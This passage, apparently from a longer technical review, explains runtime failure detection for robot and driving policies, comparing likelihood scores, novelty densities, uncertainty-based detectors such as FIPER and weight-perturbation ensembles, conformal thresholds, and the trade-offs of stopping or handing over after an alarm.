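Each version of the planner ran 150 simulated screwdriver trials. The hand kept the screwdriver in place in 81.3% of trials with the stopping rule and 76.0% without it, a difference of eight trials that could easily be chance. With the likelihood also removed from the plan scores, the rate fell to 46.7%. Most of the benefit therefore came from choosing physically plausible plans rather than from stopping. On the other three simulated tasks, the threshold was set so low that the rule had no effect.

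On a real robot, the hand kept the screwdriver in place in 28 of 30 trials, but it took an average of only 2.6 actions per trial. The goal was a quarter turn (1.57 radians), and an average of 0.77 radians remained. Stopping early makes a drop less likely, regardless of what triggers the stop. The researchers did not test the real hand without the stopping rule, or with a rule that always stops after two or three actions, so the value of the likelihood signal on the real hand is uncertain.

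### Why likelihood might warn here but not on the road

No experiment has compared the hands and the driving planner under the same conditions, so the explanations are conjecture. The most important difference is probably that the driving model scores how likely an expert is to follow a plan, whereas *PLUME* scores how well an action fits the movement it is supposed to cause. *PLUME* was even trained on failures, with the hand dropping the screwdriver in 11.9% of the 8,059 training trajectories. A similar check in a car would test whether the steering command could produce the planned path. It might catch an impossible sideways jump, but it would pass a plan to drive into a wall, because that plan is physically possible.

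The 2025 alarm is closer to an expert density, but it may also measure how rare the context is. Its diffusion model covers whole trajectories, including the starting state, and the published formula appears to score all of this. If so, the alarm uses log q(x, y) instead of log q(y|x), and a rare starting state lowers the score. This reading is uncertain because Kumar and colleagues describe the score as proportional to the likelihood of a trajectory given the state.

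The hands also score sampled plans, whereas the driving planner scores the best plan it can find, and that plan's score may be too high. But sampling alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because in the *Shifts* driving test, the average log-likelihood of sampled paths barely distinguished new cities from Moscow.

The kind of shift may matter more. A push on the screwdriver changes a few quantities that the system measures directly, such as the screwdriver's tilt and the finger positions. A roundabout changes a large laser grid, but short stretches of the roundabout can still resemble ordinary lanes.

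Finally, the researchers tuned the *PLUME* threshold with hindsight on trials of the same task, which made the test favourable. The same threshold might work badly with a different tool. A better threshold could not have made the driving score useful if its values before a crash overlapped heavily with those in safe driving.

### Scoring the surroundings instead

A robot can also monitor the context directly. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) fitted a density to observations from successful runs of robot arms. Each observation consists of the robot's state and features extracted from camera images. Their model is a reversible flow between observations and Gaussian noise.

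One of their scores is the log-density of the observation, but computing it requires a quantity that is hard to estimate in many dimensions. The researchers prefer to transform the observation into a noise vector z and use its squared length, ‖z‖², as the score. A longer vector has a lower density under the Gaussian and so indicates an unfamiliar observation. They report that this score worked particularly well across their simulated and real tasks.

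Densities fitted to contexts can fail badly at identifying unfamiliar ones. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained several kinds of generative model on photographs of objects such as dogs and trucks. The models assigned higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to photographs of the kind they were trained on.

Suppose a context has 100 independent Gaussian features, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the training data. The squared length of a familiar context averages 100. If something covers the camera and halves every feature's standard deviation, the squared length averages 25 and the log-density rises by 37.5 nats. The covered camera would then produce a higher density than almost any normal scene, so an alarm that responds only to low density would not go off. An alarm that also responded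 to unusually short vectors would catch the problem, because familiar squared lengths have a standard deviation of only about 14.

Other explanations concern what the models learn about images. In *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) argue that simple images receive high densities because they contain less detail to predict. They correct for this using the size of the compressed image. In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) found that flows mostly learn relations between neighbouring pixels, which very different images share. Flows detected out-of-distribution images better when trained on features from an image-recognition network.

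This supports Xu and colleagues' use of extracted features, but those features can omit important information. If the extractor produces the same output for a red and a green traffic light, a density fitted to that output gives both the same likelihood. Even an accurate measure of novelty would not be enough to detect failure, because robots can succeed in unfamiliar contexts. In one of Xu and colleagues' tests, an arm trained with white and grey towels sometimes managed to clean up a spill with a green one.

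### Novel surroundings and uncertain actions

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a failure detector designed to avoid alarms when a situation is new but harmless. It raises an alarm only when the observations look unfamiliar and the policy's actions are also uncertain. It works with policies that generate short sequences of actions by diffusion or flow matching, and it needs no examples of failure.

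To measure novelty, FIPER uses a fixed network with random weights that converts the policy's image features into a list of numbers. A second network learns from successful runs to reproduce this list. It is usually accurate for familiar observations, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar one.

FIPER measures uncertainty about the action by sampling many action sequences and estimating their entropy, which is low when the samples fall into a few narrow groups. At the T-junction, half the samples might turn left and half right. Their variance would be large, but their entropy would be fairly low because the samples within each group are similar. Both signals cover a sliding window of recent steps, so a single odd camera image does not trigger the alarm.

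Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two real ones. They changed the sizes of blocks, rotated a rope that a robot had to fold, and moved a chair that it had to push. The threshold and the way of combining the signals made a large difference:

| Alarm rule | Failures caught | Successful runs with a false alarm | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals, sensitive threshold | 91% | 35% | 30% of the time limit |
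| Both signals, stricter threshold | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Either signal, constant threshold | 93% | 57% | 20% |

If one run in ten fails, only about 22% of the sensitive version's alarms are correct, compared with 33% of the stricter version's. The average of the detection rate and the rate of correctly passing successful runs was 96% for pushing a chair but 66% for sorting blocks. The researchers chose the window length and threshold type that worked best across these same tasks, so the figures may be somewhat optimistic.

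FIPER can miss failures when a policy is confidently wrong. If causal confusion produces a sharp but mistaken plan in an unfamiliar context, the novelty signal may be high while the entropy stays low, and FIPER raises no alarm. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two other detectors and raises an alarm if either responds. This rule can catch failures that only one detector picks up, but it also produces the false alarms of both.

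### Disturbing the policy's weights

Vision-language-action models are large robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output actions. Training several of them as an ensemble takes a lot of computation. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, instead make four copies of one trained model and add small random changes to some of the weights in each. They give the original and the copies the same observation and the same random noise, then measure the variance of the resulting actions. Only the original controls the robot. As in an ensemble, the variance estimates epistemic uncertainty, but it is calculated from actions, whereas Filos and colleagues compared log-likelihoods.

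Lee and Har ran 6,000 simulated trials with changes to object positions, backgrounds or the appearance of objects. They also trained a real robot to put a green cup in a box and tested it with a black cup. ROC-AUC here is the probability that a failed run scores above a successful one:

| Detector | Simulated trials | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Variance after changing the weights | 86.6% | 86.2% |
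| Entropy of sampled actions | 84.3% | 71.6% |
| Variance of sampled actions | 81.4% | 80.3% |
| Novelty, measured with a random network | 73.6% | 94.8% |
| Distance from groups of familiar features | 62.5% | 82.2% |

Changing the weights worked best on average in simulation, with alarms about 56% of the way through the failed runs it detected. In one example, the alarm came before the robot mistakenly put a bowl where the plate had been in training. The copies can therefore disagree even when the original repeats memorised behaviour. But in trials that moved the objects in another group of tasks, the ROC-AUC was only 64%.

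The novelty detector did best on the real robot. Lee and Har suggest that novelty is a better sign of failure in a single, tightly controlled task. The ranking is also uncertain because it is based on only 20 failures and 30 successes.

Their method needs no further training, but someone must choose how strongly to disturb the weights. The best strength was 0.6 in simulation and 0.1 on the real robot, where 0.3 reduced the ROC-AUC to 40%, worse than chance. The researchers chose these values using runs that included failures, so an engineer with no recorded failures would need another way to choose the strength.

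### What a false-alarm guarantee covers

Many of these detectors set their thresholds by conformal prediction, which uses past runs to limit the rate of false alarms. To limit the rate to 5%, Lee and Har record the highest score in each of 50 successful runs and set the threshold at the second highest of these scores. A new successful run from the same distribution then has about a 4% chance of exceeding the threshold. With only ten past runs, as in Römer and colleagues' real tasks, the chance would be 9% even with the threshold at the highest recorded score.

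The guarantee applies only to successful runs, so a detector can satisfy it and still miss every failure. It also requires past and future runs to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) notes this requirement and says it is standard practice to calibrate on familiar tasks, because unseen tasks are not available in advance. Unfamiliar contexts, where a robot most needs the alarm, break the requirement.

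A learned monitor can raise false alarms much more often than intended on new tasks. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) set one learned monitor's threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate on validation data, but the rate averaged 26.5% on held-out tasks.

They also found that run length can inflate the usual measures of detection. All 262 failures in their simulated runs lasted until the 220-step limit, so counting steps alone separated failures from successes perfectly. One monitor, which counted the time since the robot last made progress, had a ROC-AUC of 97.9% over complete runs but only 63.7% over an early part of each run. Lee and Har use the highest score in each run, which gives longer runs more chances to produce a high one. If their failed runs also tended to last longer, their ROC-AUC figures are partly inflated.

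### Deciding what to do after an alarm

An accurate alarm is useful only if the robot has a better option than carrying on. To test whether it does, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues saved the simulator and policy states throughout each run. They then restarted many times from each saved point, with or without a scripted recovery in which the arm pauses, releases any object it holds and backs away before the policy resumes.

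One policy failed in 66 runs on a set of altered tasks. In 14 of these runs, the robot had about an even chance or better of succeeding by carrying on from at least one saved point. The scripted recovery raised that number to 33. However, in a test with a deliberately weakened version of the same policy, the recovery reduced the number of rescuable runs from 50 to 43 out of 51. A fixed recovery can therefore interrupt a policy that would have corrected itself.

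To choose a suitable recovery, a robot must know what went wrong, which is also harder in unfamiliar situations. One detector in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), tested on a real robot, correctly identified the type of failure in 54% of cases under familiar conditions and 22% under unfamiliar ones, compared with 20% for random guessing.

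The robot can also stop, reset and start again. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues measure losses in resets and count a typical successful run as 0.1 of a reset. Stopping a hopeless run at once saves at most 220 steps, or about 0.23 resets. Stopping a run that would have succeeded wastes a reset and requires a new attempt, for a total loss of about 1.3 resets. The policy above succeeded about six times for every failure, so even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would stop being worthwhile once it interrupted about 3% of successful runs.

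The monitor that counted time since progress caught 88% of this policy's failures, but only at step 133 on average. Its false-alarm rate had to be at most 1% for it to be worth using, but was 7.25%, so using it was worse than never intervening. A simple timer that stopped every run at step 168 did better than the monitor and about as well as never intervening. None of the monitors was demonstrably better than never intervening for the two strong policies, although one was in some tests of weaker policies, which failed more often.

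This calculation counts only the time lost to a failure, which is reasonable for a simulated arm that runs out of time but not for a car that might hit someone. If each failure also caused damage equivalent to one reset, and an immediate stop would prevent that damage, the ideal detector could interrupt up to about 13% of successful runs and still be worth using. If the damage were equivalent to ten resets, the limit would be about 56%. A false-alarm rate that makes a monitor useless for stacking blocks may therefore be acceptable where failures are dangerous.

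### When stopping is unsafe

Stopping suits the screwdriver experiments. The base of the screwdriver sits in a fixed position on the table, and the 2025 method assumes that nothing is moving before each action. If the hand stops, its fingers can usually keep holding the tool. Stopping is less useful in another *PLUME* task, where a finger flicks a disk towards a target, because the hand cannot control the disk after the flick.

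A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres in a second, but needs about 16 metres to stop if it brakes at 6 metres per second squared. If an alarm sounds one second before the car would hit a wall, the car still hits the wall at about 18 km/h, even if the brakes act immediately. Detectors that recognise an approaching collision one second ahead, as De Vita and colleagues' did in simulation, may therefore reduce the damage without preventing the crash. Stopping can also be dangerous in itself, such as on a level crossing or in a fast lane with traffic behind.

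Handing control to a person takes even longer, because the person has to notice the alarm and understand the scene. If a robot takes a minute to fold a rope, an alarm halfway through leaves plenty of time, but a driver with only a few seconds to take over may not have enough.

The car could instead switch to a simpler planner. In the *Dash2Sim* roadworks test, a rule-based planner clearly outscored the learned ones, so it is a plausible fallback, though the test did not involve switching planners after an alarm. Switching would help little if both planners relied on the same wrong information about the road. The fallback also has to take over while it can still handle the situation. An alarm that responds to unfamiliar surroundings could help, because it may sound before the car has to choose a difficult manoeuvre. The car could then slow down while the road is still clear, which would give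 it more time to react and shorten its stopping distance.
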